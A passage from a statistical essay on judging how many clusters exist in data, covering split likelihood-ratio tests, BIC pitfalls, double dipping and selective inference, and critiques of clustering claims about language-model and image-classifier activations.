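Because the weight starts well away from zero, the test mostly avoids the case in which the new component could be anywhere. Statisticians first developed the test for one dimension, and Kasahara and Shimotsu extended it to several dimensions and to any k. They report good accuracy and power in simulations. But the test's large-sample distribution depends on the third and fourth derivatives of the Gaussian density, which multiply quickly as the dimension grows. Their formulas give 935 derivatives in ten dimensions and about 14.7 billion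 in 768, so a researcher would have to reduce activations to a few dimensions before using the test.

Wasserman and colleagues' alternative, the split likelihood-ratio test, needs neither simulation nor a large-sample formula:

1. Split the data at random into two halves, D₀ and D₁.
2. Fit k + 1 components to D₁.
3. Fit k components to D₀.
4. Compute the likelihood of D₀ under each fitted model, and divide the larger model's likelihood by the smaller model's.
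5. Reject k components at the 5% level if the ratio is at least 20.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let p be the true density and q any density chosen without looking at D₀. The expected value of q(y)/p(y) for a point drawn from p is

∫ (q(y)/p(y)) p(y) dy ≤ ∫ q(y) dy = 1

The points are independent, so the expected ratio for all of D₀ is also at most 1. If k components are enough, the best k-component fit to D₀ has at least as high a likelihood on D₀ as the true distribution, so replacing the true distribution with this fit in the denominator cannot raise the ratio. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. This argument holds for any sample size, number of dimensions or likelihood shape.

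The guarantee requires EM to find the best k-component fit. If EM misses it, the denominator is too small and the test can reject too often. A poor fit of the larger model only reduces power. The guarantee also requires independent data points, because the argument multiplies probabilities across them, but activations from neighbouring tokens are dependent. Assigning whole documents to one half or the other makes the halves independent but leaves the dependence within each half.

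The random split adds noise to the result. Researchers can reduce it by averaging the ratio over many splits, which preserves the guarantee, but picking the split with the highest ratio breaks it. They can also test k = 1, then k = 2 and so on, stopping at the first k that the test does not reject. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a false rejection cannot occur until k reaches the true number of components. The procedure gives only a lower bound on the number of components.

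The guarantee costs power. Shi and Drton simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, in which some of the points came from a second component 0.38 standard deviations above the first. These are the shares of data sets in which each test found the second component:

| Points from the second component | Ordinary test, log log n threshold | Split test, equal halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 0.2% |
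| 12% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 23% | 77.9% | 21.8% |
| 46% | 99.8% | 84.7% |

Both tests would do worse on real data. The simulation treats the main component's mean and variance as known, so even a shift in the overall average is evidence of a second component. Shi and Drton also prove that, as the data grow, the smallest detectable effect shrinks at the same rate for both tests. When the data are split into equal halves, the split test needs an effect about 1.4 times as large as the ordinary test does. However, the gap between the tests closes slowly. With ten million points and an effect scaled down to match, the ordinary test succeeded 84% of the time and the split test 38%.

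Wasserman and colleagues compared the split test with the bootstrap on 200 points from two equal components, at the 10% significance level. The split test gave almost no false positives and had reasonable power once the means were more than two standard deviations apart. The bootstrap had more power and also controlled false positives in this simulation. The bootstrap is therefore the better choice for detecting extra components when the dimension is low and enough computing power is available. The split test suits cases where a false claim would have serious consequences or where thousands of refits are impractical.

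### What an extra component costs under the BIC

Many researchers run no test and instead choose the k with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2ℓₖ + p ln n

Here p is the number of free parameters. The first term measures fit and the second penalises complexity. In one dimension an extra component adds three parameters, which raises the penalty by 3 ln n, so it improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.5 ln n. At n = 10,000 that is 13.8 nats in total (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithm is natural), or about 0.0014 nats per point, which makes a typical point only 0.14% more probable. At n = 1,000,000 it is 20.7 nats, or about 0.00002 per point.

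If the populations are Gaussian, this standard is strict. At n = 10,000, it requires λ to exceed 27.6, whereas the 5% threshold is 12.6 even with six degrees of freedom, so chance alone will rarely produce an extra component.

The BIC can favour too many components when a population is not Gaussian, because a single Gaussian's misfit per point stays the same as n grows, while the gain per point required to add a component shrinks towards zero. For example, if a single population has a Laplace distribution, the best single Gaussian fits it worse than the true distribution does by about 0.072 nats per point. A second component that made up only half of this gap would lower the BIC from about 250 points onwards. With a million points, a third, fourth or fifth component needs to improve the fit by only 0.00002 nats per point, so the researcher would report several populations where there is one.

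In many dimensions the BIC can also err in the opposite direction, by selecting too few components. A component with its own full covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has 296,065 parameters, so at n = 10,000 adding one must raise the log-likelihood by about 136 nats per point. If the data form two round, equally large clusters with centres six standard deviations apart, using two Gaussians instead of one raises it by only about 0.46 nats per point. The BIC would not select two components until the researcher had more than four million points. If the components share one covariance matrix, an extra one adds only 769 parameters and must raise the log-likelihood by 0.35 nats per point at n = 10,000, so the BIC selects two. The number of clusters found can therefore depend on the covariance setting, which papers may mention only in passing.

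### When no number of components is right

The BIC approximates a Bayesian calculation that uses the data to update a prior probability for each k to a posterior probability. *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that when the model is slightly wrong, the posterior probability of each finite k goes to zero as the data grow. Slightly wrong here means that finite mixtures of the chosen components can approximate the data's distribution as closely as one likes but cannot match it exactly. The theorem also requires the component family to meet some regularity conditions, which Gaussians with unknown means and covariances do.

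The proof starts from the fact that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on distributions ever closer to the true one. But for any fixed k, mixtures of at most k components cannot get arbitrarily close to the true distribution. If a sequence of such mixtures approached it without any component shrinking to a spike or flattening out to nothing, the limit would itself be a mixture of at most k components, which the true distribution is not. Cai and colleagues show that sequences whose components do shrink or flatten in this way cannot approach the true distribution either. The posterior probability of every fixed k therefore goes to zero. If the researcher sets a maximum number of components, the posterior typically concentrates on that maximum, so the result reflects the researcher's choice.

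Cai and colleagues illustrated the theorem with data sets of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two Gaussians, the posterior settled on the right number of components. When the data came from one or two Laplace distributions, it kept moving to higher numbers as the data sets grew. The same happened with two Gaussians when 1% of the points came from a Laplace distribution elsewhere on the line, even though three would have been a defensible answer, since those points form a small group of their own.

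Their tests on real data are more worrying because the answer looks convincing. On gene-expression measurements from 3,008 mouse brain cells, the posterior matched the known number of cell types when the analysis used 100 cells, then shifted to higher numbers as they added more. It was concentrated on a few values at each sample size, so a researcher who used only one size would have seen no sign that the answer depended on it.

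One reply to the theorem is that it describes infinite data. Cai and colleagues themselves allow that the posterior may be useful in a finite sample if the analyst accounts for how the answer varies with sample size. This helps a biologist with 200 tissue samples more than an interpretability researcher, who can easily collect millions of activations. With that much data, the BIC can favor extra components to fit departures from the Gaussian shape that are far too small to matter.

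A more flexible component shape can postpone the problem, but the theorem still applies unless that shape is exactly right. Some researchers go further and let each component be a mixture itself. Cai and colleagues noted that nobody had yet worked out how the estimated number of components behaves in those models.

Other statisticians change the inference instead, by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. This gives the data less weight and tolerates some error in the model. Wasserman and colleagues show that the split test keeps its guarantee with this change. But someone has to choose the power, which amounts to deciding how much misfit to ignore. The number of components is then a useful measure of how many Gaussians it takes to describe the data to within a stated tolerance, but it is not a count of populations.

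Even when the theorem applies, a mixture with too many components can still describe the density of the data very well. A researcher can therefore use it to flag unusual activations, for example, without believing that the components are real.

Formal tests have the same problem. If the true distribution is not a finite Gaussian mixture, then "k Gaussian components" is false for every k, and a powerful enough test will eventually reject every k. As with SigClust, such a rejection is correct but does not show that there are more than k populations.

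### Components and peaks

Someone who hears that activations form five clusters will probably picture five separate concentrations of points. A component need not look like that. Take two equally large Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and means at −m and m:

f(x) = ½φ(x − m) + ½φ(x + m)

where φ is the standard normal density. Whether there is a dip between them depends on the curvature at the midpoint, which is

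f″(0) = (m² − 1)φ(m)

A mixture of two Gaussians with equal weights and equal standard deviations has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, because only then does the density dip at the midpoint. When the means are closer, the mixture has two components but only one peak, and a likelihood-based test can still find both components given enough data.

The number of peaks can be smaller or larger than the number of components. The Laplace distribution has one peak, but a Gaussian mixture needs more and more components to match it more closely. In two or more dimensions, two long Gaussians that cross near their ends can produce a third peak where they overlap.

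A count of peaks does not depend on the exact shape of the populations. A single-peaked distribution has one peak however many points the researcher collects, so the dip test avoids the BIC's problem with large samples. A researcher who claims that the data fall into visibly separate groups should therefore look for peaks. Tests for peaks miss overlapping populations, so claims about those have to rest on a count of components, and the researcher then needs a reason from outside the fit to believe that each population has the assumed shape.

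### Two clusters or forty-two

The September 2026 retest of the claim about time metaphors shows how large these counts can get. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" of language models that give similar answers to open-ended prompts. In their main example, 25 models answered "Write a metaphor involving time", and the responses formed two clusters, one of river metaphors and one of weaver metaphors. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* reanalyses 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, 50 from each of 43 models. The clusters are groups of vectors that a separate embedding model produced from the responses, so the dispute concerns the models' outputs, not their internals.

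The retest scaled the vectors to length 1 and fitted mixtures of up to 750 von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are roughly equivalent to round Gaussians on the surface of a sphere. The BIC selected 42 components for 128-dimensional vectors and 44 for 256-dimensional ones. HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves out scattered ones, found five clusters. A method that counts groups in a network of near neighbours gave an estimate of four. With coarser settings, both of these methods returned two.

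Cai and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to distrust the 42 as a count of kinds of response. Nobody expects embedded sentences to follow von Mises–Fisher distributions exactly, so a count that assumes they do should tend to grow with the amount of data. According to the retest, the BIC can split clusters too finely in high dimensions, and it chose only 16 to 18 components on samples of 750 responses from the same pool. If each component has its own centre, spread and weight, an extra one in 128 dimensions must raise the log-likelihood by about 0.57 nats per response to improve the BIC with 750 responses, but by only 0.23 with 2,150.

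The smaller samples may also have given fewer components because each contained only 15 models. Selection by BIC gave 16 to 18 components for 15 models and 42 to 44 for 43 models, as expected if most components captured the style of a single model. The retest did not include a check for this, and its own collection of 750 responses from 15 newer models gave 31 components, so the match may be a coincidence. Varying the number of responses per model while keeping the models fixed would help separate the effect of sample size from that of the number of models.

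The large counts are also weaker evidence against two clusters than they seem. Two populations with irregular shapes would need many components too, so BIC's choice of 42 does not rule them out. The language model's labels for the metaphors in each response are better evidence. In the original researchers' data, 90.2% of responses compared time to a river and only 3.3% compared it to weaving, which was not even the second most common image (a response could contain more than one). These figures contradict the description of two primary clusters, but they don't support 42 kinds of metaphor either, since most of the 42 components must divide up responses about rivers.

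The same doubt applies to methods that use the BIC on a model's internals, such as the interpretability method MonoQPM. A simple check is to refit the mixture on random subsets of increasing size, drawn from the same distribution of prompts. If the number of components keeps rising, it reflects the amount of data at least as much as the network's structure.

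## Finding and testing clusters on the same data

After choosing a number of groups, researchers usually try to show that the groups differ, for example by comparing their average activations with a t-test. If they use the same data to form the groups and to test them, the result will almost always be significant, even if there is only one population. Statisticians call this double dipping.

### One population cut in half

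Take 100 draws from a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and cut them at their mean. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, so the halves differ by 1.6. Inside each half the standard deviation is only about 0.6, because each half covers only one side of the bell curve. A t-test divides the difference by its standard error:

t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

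For groups fixed in advance, a t of about 2 is enough for significance at the 0.05 level. A t of 13 gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, even though all the draws come from one population. With 10,000 draws, t would be about 130.

The t-test fails here because it assumes the difference would average zero in a single population, but the cut produces a difference of about 1.6 even then. SigClust avoids this mistake by clustering each simulated data set too, so clustering exaggerates the separation in the simulated data as it does in the real data.

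Double dipping makes confidence intervals least reliable when the structure is weak or absent. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. The intervals contained the true difference 91% of the time when the signal was strong, 86% when it was medium, and 37% when there was none.

### Why holding out data does not help

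Finding the clusters in one half of the data and testing them in the other does not solve the problem, because the new points have no cluster labels and the researcher has to assign each one to the nearest old centre. In the example the centres are near −0.8 and 0.8, so this rule splits 100 new draws at about zero. The means of the two new groups again differ by 1.6, and t is again about 13. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2022) reports a simulation of this procedure on two-dimensional data without clusters, in which the p-values were still far too small.

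Held-out data helps if the test needs no labels, as with the split likelihood-ratio test. A researcher can also choose a direction using one half of the data, project the other half onto it, and apply the dip test to all the projected points together.

### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues use all the data both to find the clusters and to test them, and they adjust the p-value to account for this. Their model gives each point its own mean μᵢ and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction. The null hypothesis is that the average of the μᵢ is the same in both clusters. The p-value is the probability, under this hypothesis, that a data set which produces the same two clusters has cluster centres at least as far apart as those observed.

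The calculation has four steps:

1. Cluster the data and measure the distance D between the two centres.
2. Slide the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their centres, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Find the set S of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters.
4. Take the distribution that the distance would have under the null hypothesis for groups fixed in advance, restrict it to S, and find the share of it at or above D.

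In the example, the difference between two fixed groups of 50 would have a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose the point nearest the cut is 0.01 away from it. If the halves move more than 0.02 closer together, that point crosses the cut and the groups change, so S contains only distances above 1.58. Distances above 1.58 are extraordinarily unlikely for fixed groups, but about 45% of them are also above 1.6, so the p-value is about 0.45. If there were a wide gap between the clusters, they could move much closer without any point changing sides, and the p-value would be tiny.

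Gao and colleagues tried the selective test on 600 immune cells of a single type, which they divided into three clusters. An ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, while the selective test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. With 200 cells from each of three types, the selective test gave p-values that were all below 10⁻²⁷.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) restricts the comparison further, to data sets in which k-means, from the same random start, assigns every point to the same cluster at every iteration as in the observed data. This makes the calculation feasible and keeps the test valid, but reduces power because it uses up information.

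### The variance and the loss of power

The researcher has to supply σ. If it is too small, the test gives too many false positives. Gao and colleagues prove that an overestimate is safe in large samples. The simplest overestimate is the standard deviation of all the data pooled, which includes the distance between the clusters and therefore overestimates σ more when they are further apart. Chen and Witten recommend an estimate based on medians, which is accurate if few entries of the means differ from zero. If the coordinates are correlated, as they are in activation space, the test needs the whole covariance matrix.

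The cost in power is easy to work out for two equally large Gaussian populations on a line, cut at the overall mean. These are the approximate shares of samples in which the selective test gives a p-value below 0.05:

| Distance between the population means, in standard deviations | With the true σ | With the pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one population) | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
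| 3 | 61% | 20% |
| 4 | 85% | 45% |

For overlapping populations like these, the selective test has little more power with a million tokens than with a few hundred. Extra points make the estimated difference between the means more precise, but they also fill the space beside the cut, so the clusters can move less before a point changes sides, and the two effects cancel. The dip test does gain power with more data if the density has two peaks. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, simulated the same kind of mixture and found the dip test the most powerful of their methods, especially when the populations were at least three standard deviations apart.

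The selective test can also miss obvious differences. In penguin data, Gao and colleagues got p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked far apart. The clusters could not move much closer without their membership changing, which made a small p-value hard to get. A third cluster between the two being tested has the same effect. When Hivert and colleagues divided two populations into four clusters and compared the outermost pair, the test failed to detect the difference at every distance they tried. They recovered power by testing neighbouring pairs and combining the p-values.

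### Data thinning

Data thinning splits each number in two, instead of splitting the set of points. For a value y from a Gaussian with variance σ², the researcher draws random noise ζ with variance σ²/4 and computes

y₁ = y/2 + ζ and y₂ = y/2 − ζ

The covariance of the two parts is σ²/4 − σ²/4 = 0, and for Gaussians this makes them independent. The researcher clusters the first parts and tests the second parts. Each second part keeps the label its first part received. In the example, splitting the points at the mean of their first parts leaves an average difference of zero between the two groups' second parts, and an ordinary t-test is valid.

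This works only if the variance is correct. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) derive the false-positive rate under a wrong variance in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*. By their formula, an estimate 10% too low raises the rate from 5% to about 7% with 100 points and to about 99% with 10,000. An estimate 10% too high raises it to about 97% with 10,000 points, so overestimating the variance is unsafe here, although it is safe in selective inference.

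If the data do contain clusters, the right variance to use is the variance within each cluster, which the researcher cannot estimate without knowing the clusters. Hivert and colleagues conclude that the method is circular for this purpose. They also tested a version for count data on 454 cells of one type, thinning each of 500 genes separately. The false-positive rate was 100%, because the genes were correlated and the first part of one gene's counts carried information about the second part of another's. Thinning activations one coordinate at a time would have the same problem. A Gaussian version can account for the correlations, but it needs the full covariance matrix.

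### What a rejection establishes

A small selective p-value is evidence that two groups have different average means, but not that they are discrete types. Suppose a model represents temperature as a position along a line, and the prompts cover the temperatures evenly. The line is ten times as long as σ, the standard deviation of the noise around each position. K-means with k = 2 cuts the line in the middle, even though there is no natural boundary there. The hot and cold halves have different means, so the null hypothesis is false, and the test rejects it about 79% of the time when it uses the true σ.

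With the pooled standard deviation, the rejection rate falls to about 11%, because the test then treats the whole length of the line as noise around one mean. The choice of σ therefore partly decides what counts as a single population. For measurements of cells, σ can refer to measurement error. A network computes the same activation each time it processes the same text, so σ has to describe variation between inputs. The dispute is about how much of that variation belongs within one type.

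The same ambiguity appears in real data. Chen and Witten divided 1,500 handwritten images of the digit 0 into six clusters. Most selective p-values were modest, but some were small, mainly for pairs of clusters whose average images looked different. The test cannot distinguish whether those pairs are distinct ways of writing a zero or opposite ends of a continuous range of slants and widths.

Researchers often ask which coordinates distinguish the clusters, and double dipping can mislead them even if the clusters are real. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, simulated two populations that differed in only some coordinates. The ordinary test gave p-values that were too small for the coordinates with no true difference. Their selective version of the test corrects this. They suggest that a real difference in at least one coordinate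 should raise confidence in the clusters. This is reasonable if the alternative is that all the points share a single mean, but not if the alternative is a continuum.

Hivert and colleagues look for a gap between two clusters by applying the dip test to both, together with any clusters between them. On four measurements of three penguin species, the dip test was significant in only 2 of 12 comparisons, while ordinary t-tests were significant in 11. The species are discrete types, but they overlap on most single measurements.

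### Tokens from the same document

The selective tests for hierarchical and k-means clustering assume independent data points, but tokens from one document share a topic, a style and much of their context. If each document contributes m tokens, and two tokens from the same document have correlation ρ in the quantity of interest, then n tokens give an average about as precise as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

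independent tokens would. With 100 documents of 500 tokens each and a correlation of 0.1, the 50,000 tokens are worth about 980. If most documents fall entirely in one group or the other, a t-test that ignores the correlation gives a t about seven times too large, so a reported t of 13 should be less than 2. The clusters may also simply be documents. For example, an apparent kind of refusal could consist of tokens from three long conversations.

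*Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (2023) extends selective inference to dependent data points, but the researcher must know how the points depend on one another, and the conditioning still reduces power. *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) estimates the correlation within groups from the data. In simulations, its confidence intervals were narrower than those from sample splitting, but the method is for choosing variables in a fitted model, not for clusters. The simplest solution for activations is to take one token per document. A researcher who needs more tokens should at least keep each document whole when splitting or resampling the data.

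### Many layers, values of k and seeds

A search over 24 layers, nine values of k (2 to 10) and five random seeds produces 1,080 clusterings. If none of the layers contains clusters and the researcher runs one valid test on each clustering, about 54 will be significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.00005. Reaching that threshold with a simulation-based p-value would require at least 21,600 simulated data sets per clustering. Testing every pair of clusters within each clustering raises the number of tests to 19,800.

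Yun and He (2024), in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*, replace the pairwise tests with a single test of whether all the chosen clusters have the same average mean. They note that the Bonferroni correction becomes more conservative as the number of clusters grows. They also warn that if a researcher chooses which pairs to test after seeing the clusters, for example by picking the closest pair, the p-value must account for that selection too.

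Even after a Bonferroni correction, the top-ranked result can be less reliable than its stated confidence level. Neufeld and colleagues simulated several candidates, one of which was truly the best, and computed corrected 90% intervals for whichever ranked first. The intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate ranked first. A researcher who reports the layer with the clearest clusters likewise risks overstating how clear they are.

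A better correction is to repeat the whole search on simulated datasets without clusters and compare the best score on the real data with the best score from each simulated search. This accounts for different seeds and neighbouring layers giving similar results, provided the simulated data keep the correlations between layers.

The researcher can instead explore freely in one set of documents, choose a layer, a value of k and a seed, then cluster a second set from scratch with those settings and run one selective test. Holding out documents works here because only the settings carry over, and the selective test accounts for the new clusters. Neufeld and colleagues point out that selective inference on the original data requires an exact description of how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis, so using a second set is also the practical choice when nobody recorded the exploration.

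## Clusters and sub-concepts in activation space

Many papers sort a model's activations into groups and give each group a meaning, such as a part of speech or a kind of request. Fewer compare the groups with what the same procedure finds in data without clusters. Abrahao made that comparison for 14 language models and found that most of the apparent separation could be explained without clusters.

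### Token categories in 14 language models

The models are from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The ten token categories are the k-means groups introduced earlier. They are based on activations one layer before the last and on tokens that came next at least 50 times in a set of Wikipedia articles. Abrahao used ten categories as an illustration rather than an estimate, and also ran the analysis with 20 and 50 categories and with parts of speech instead of clusters. Different random starts gave similar but not identical categories.

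The variance of the activations splits exactly into three parts:

total = context within a token + differences between tokens in a category + differences between categories

Variation among positions with the same next token, which reflects context, made up 79–91% of the total in 13 of the models. Differences between tokens in the same category made up 4–13%, and differences between categories made up 4–12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where context made up 69% and differences between categories 28%. Abrahao treats this model as a degenerate case because its category centres lie almost on one line. The shares barely changed when the number of tokens rose from about 500 to about 25,000.

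Categories can be separate even when they account for a small share of the variance. In the earlier example of two round clusters in 768 dimensions that barely overlap, the difference between them accounts for only 1.2% of the variance. So the three-way split shows how much of the variance the categories account for, but not whether they are separate.

An earlier version of the work had answered that question by assigning tokens to categories at random and measuring the spread within categories divided by the squared distance between their centres. Shuffling raised this measure by a factor of 20–31 with about 500 tokens, and by a factor of 703–865 with about 25,000. This test is far too easy to pass, because a shuffled category is a random sample of tokens. Its centre therefore lies near the centre of all the data, and the squared distance between two such centres is inversely proportional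 to the number of tokens in each. Going from 50 tokens per category to 2,500 should multiply the factor by about 50 even if the arrangement of the tokens stays the same, and the actual increase was about thirtyfold.

Abrahao then ran the same procedure on covariance-matched Gaussian clouds, which contain no linguistic structure, and got ratios of 12–25 and 458–769. The ratios for the real data were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large. The shuffle ratio therefore mostly reflects how k-means behaves on any cloud that is wider in some directions than others.

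The earlier version also reported that the ten category centres pointed away from one another at nearly equal angles, as if training had spaced them out as widely as possible. The average cosine between them was about −0.10, close to the ideal of −1/9. But the researcher had first subtracted the average of the centres, so the resulting vectors v₁, …, v_K add up to zero, and

0 = ‖Σvₖ‖² = Σ‖vₖ‖² + Σ_{j≠k} vⱼ·vₖ

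If K vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. Random categories scored as well or better. After an internal audit, Abrahao withdrew the earlier version before review. The shuffle ratio was the only claim about magnitude to survive the audit, and it shrank when Abrahao later compared it with the Gaussians.

### Why the matched Gaussian is a strict null

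Clusters stretch the data along the lines that join them. A Gaussian null with the same covariance is stretched in the same way, so it reproduces part of the clusters' effect even though it has no clusters. Abrahao therefore calls the null strict and treats the factor of 1.1 to 1.75 as a lower bound on the learned structure.

A simple case shows how strict it is. Take two equally large clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres six apart. The squared distance between the centres is 36. The variance along the line joining them is 1 + 9 = 10, and if k-means cuts a Gaussian with that variance in half, the squared distance between the two halves' centres is

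4 × (2/π) × 10 ≈ 25.5

If most of the spread within the groups lies in other directions, the real clusters beat the matched Gaussian by a factor of only 1.4, even though they barely overlap. In that case, the factor can't exceed π/2 (about 1.57), however far apart the clusters are.

So a factor between 1.1 and 1.75 could occur with or without real clusters. In the same calculation, points spread evenly along a line segment exceed their matched Gaussian by a factor of about 1.2. The calculation assumes two groups, and the factors would be different for ten. The retest removes the old evidence for separate categories but doesn't establish whether they exist, and it gives no p-value for the excess. A researcher could get one by simulating many Gaussian clouds for each model, and could look for a gap between two categories by applying the dip test to held-out tokens along the line between their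 centres.

Abrahao also used untrained networks as a control, and these reportedly have an order of magnitude less category structure than trained ones. Checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model outside the original 14, are consistent with this. Differences between categories accounted for 0.2% of the variance at the start of the main training run and about 11% at the end. The contrast is weaker in Pythia, where the share begins at about 3% and ends between 5% and 11%. It also peaks at 15–21% within the first 512 training steps, then falls to about 6% before partly recovering in most sizes, so the result could depend heavily on which checkpoint a researcher examines. The control shows that training creates differences between categories, but not that the categories are discrete, because training can also create a continuum.

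### Image features split into concepts

Other researchers claim that a single feature contains several distinct sub-concepts. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, study an image classifier that describes each class by at most five features, with many classes sharing each feature. Some features respond to things that seem unrelated, and the method splits them:

1. Take the training images that the model classifies correctly, from the classes that use the feature.
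2. Record how much of each internal channel is active on each image.
3. Reduce these measurements to one number per image, using principal components and then linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates the labelled classes.
4. Fit Gaussian mixtures to these numbers and keep the number of components with the lowest BIC.

The average feature split into 2.58 concepts on photographs of 200 bird species, 2.38 on photographs of cars, and 4.93 on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

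The study has a good positive control. The researchers trained the classifier on the bird and car photographs together, and many of its features were used for both. After the method split the features into concepts, no concept mixed birds and cars in any of three network architectures, so the method clearly finds a large division when there is one. But the average feature in this experiment split into 2.64 concepts, and the control doesn't verify the divisions within birds or within cars. The researchers compare their method with the unsplit model and with a simpler way of splitting, but checking the number of concepts requires a comparison with features that have only one. The average was above two in every configuration they tried, which is a little worrying.

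Steps 3 and 4 both favour extra components. The discriminant analysis finds the direction along which the classes differ most, and the mixture is then fitted to the same images. Norrenbrock and colleagues note that a BIC difference of 10 usually counts as very strong evidence and that theirs are typically ten times larger. But when the true distribution is not exactly Gaussian, the difference grows with the number of images.

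The amount of data may also explain part of the contrast between birds and ImageNet. A feature serves about 20 species in the bird data, with some 600 training images, and about 100 classes in ImageNet, with up to 128,000 images. To lower the BIC, an extra component must raise the log-likelihood by 0.016 nats per image with 600 images, but by only 0.00014 with 128,000. The researchers found that features serving more classes tend to have more concepts, but those features also have more training images. Repeating the fit on equal numbers of images would separate the two explanations.

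The researchers argue mainly that splitting features improves the model's predictions. They have the model return a set of candidate labels that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, and score the sets by size (lower is better). On birds, their split, which averages 2.58 concepts per feature, lowered the score from 2.75 to 1.97. The simpler method, which just divides each feature's classes into similar groups, scored 2.00 with an average of two groups per feature and 1.98 with three. So splitting helps, but the score hardly changes between two, 2.58 and three concepts per feature. A second score does favour the researchers' split, at 1.03 against 1.13 and 1.25 for the simpler method.

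Better predictions after dividing a feature are weak evidence that it contains separate concepts. Dividing a feature that covers a continuous range of appearances would also improve predictions, because an image at one end of the range would no longer count as evidence for the classes at the other.

### Clusters as tools for steering

Researchers can steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, usually the difference between its average activations on two sets of prompts. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, argue that a single vector is too crude because one concept can take different forms in different contexts. Their method, CHaRS, divides each set of activations into K clusters with k-means and matches the clusters of one set to those of the other. It then moves an activation x by a weighted mix of the shifts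 between matched clusters:

x → x + α Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(x)(bⱼ − aᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are cluster centres in the first and second set, α is the strength of the intervention, and the weights wᵢⱼ(x) are larger for clusters near x.

The researchers tried values of K up to 15 and kept the one that gave the best steering. They found no clear relation between K and steering success. The best value was 5, 9, 10, 11 or 15, depending on the model and on how they applied the vector. If each concept had a fixed number of sub-concepts, one would expect success to rise up to that number and then level off.

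The gains are also less certain than they look, because the researchers chose K using results on the test prompts. In one model, steering succeeded on 95 of 104 prompts with a single vector and on 99 with the best of 14 larger values of K. Picking the best of 14 noisy results could produce much of that difference. This selection would inflate the gains in every model, so their consistency across models does not rule it out as an explanation.

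Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't require the activations to form discrete clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues start from a Gaussian mixture but end up treating its centres as anchor points instead of hidden classes. The shift varies smoothly across activation space, and anchor points spread along a continuous curve would serve the same purpose.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use mixtures on a much larger scale. They fitted each one to 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B:

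p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Each component has its own centre μₖ and its own ten main directions of spread, the columns of Wₖ, while all components share the noise Ψ. This keeps the number of parameters manageable. The researchers set the number of components in advance, at 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000, so the fit does not estimate how many groups there are.

The paper's own results suggest that a component is usually not a whole concept. A language model judged whether 670 components from the mixtures with 8,000 components shared a theme with their three nearest neighbours. It found that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour, and 20% with all three. One neighbourhood covered emotions, with separate components for happiness and surprise. Increasing the number of components made individual components narrower but did not consistently improve steering. These results are what we would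 expect if the components covered broad regions of activation space at a resolution the researcher chose.

Shafran and colleagues compared the mixture with a single Gaussian on two benchmarks that test whether a method can locate a particular piece of information in the activations. The single Gaussian did just as well for facts about places, such as the continent. It did worse for the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, reaching about 35% accuracy in both models, against 80% and 71% for the mixture. One Gaussian is therefore not enough for that task, but the mixture would also beat it if the activations lay on a curved surface rather than in separate clusters, because a curved surface takes many flat patches to cover.

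Success at a practical task can also be unrelated to the groups. Abrahao's earlier version included a detector for unfamiliar kinds of text, based on the distance from each token to the category centres. It scored 0.91–0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But only about 500 frequent tokens had a computed distance. All other tokens received a default value, and the unfamiliar texts contained more of them. When the detector used only tokens with a computed distance, its score fell to 0.36–0.45.

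### Clusters from local density

Some algorithms don't need the number of groups in advance. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. The points they clustered were not activations but susceptibilities, which describe how the model's attention heads respond when a particular token in a particular context becomes slightly more common in the data. For a token y in context x and an attention head C,

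χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

where φ_C is a quantity measured at that head, ℓ_xy is the model's loss on that token, L is its average loss, and the covariance is over small random changes to the weights w. Each of 780,000 tokens thus gets a list of numbers, one per head.

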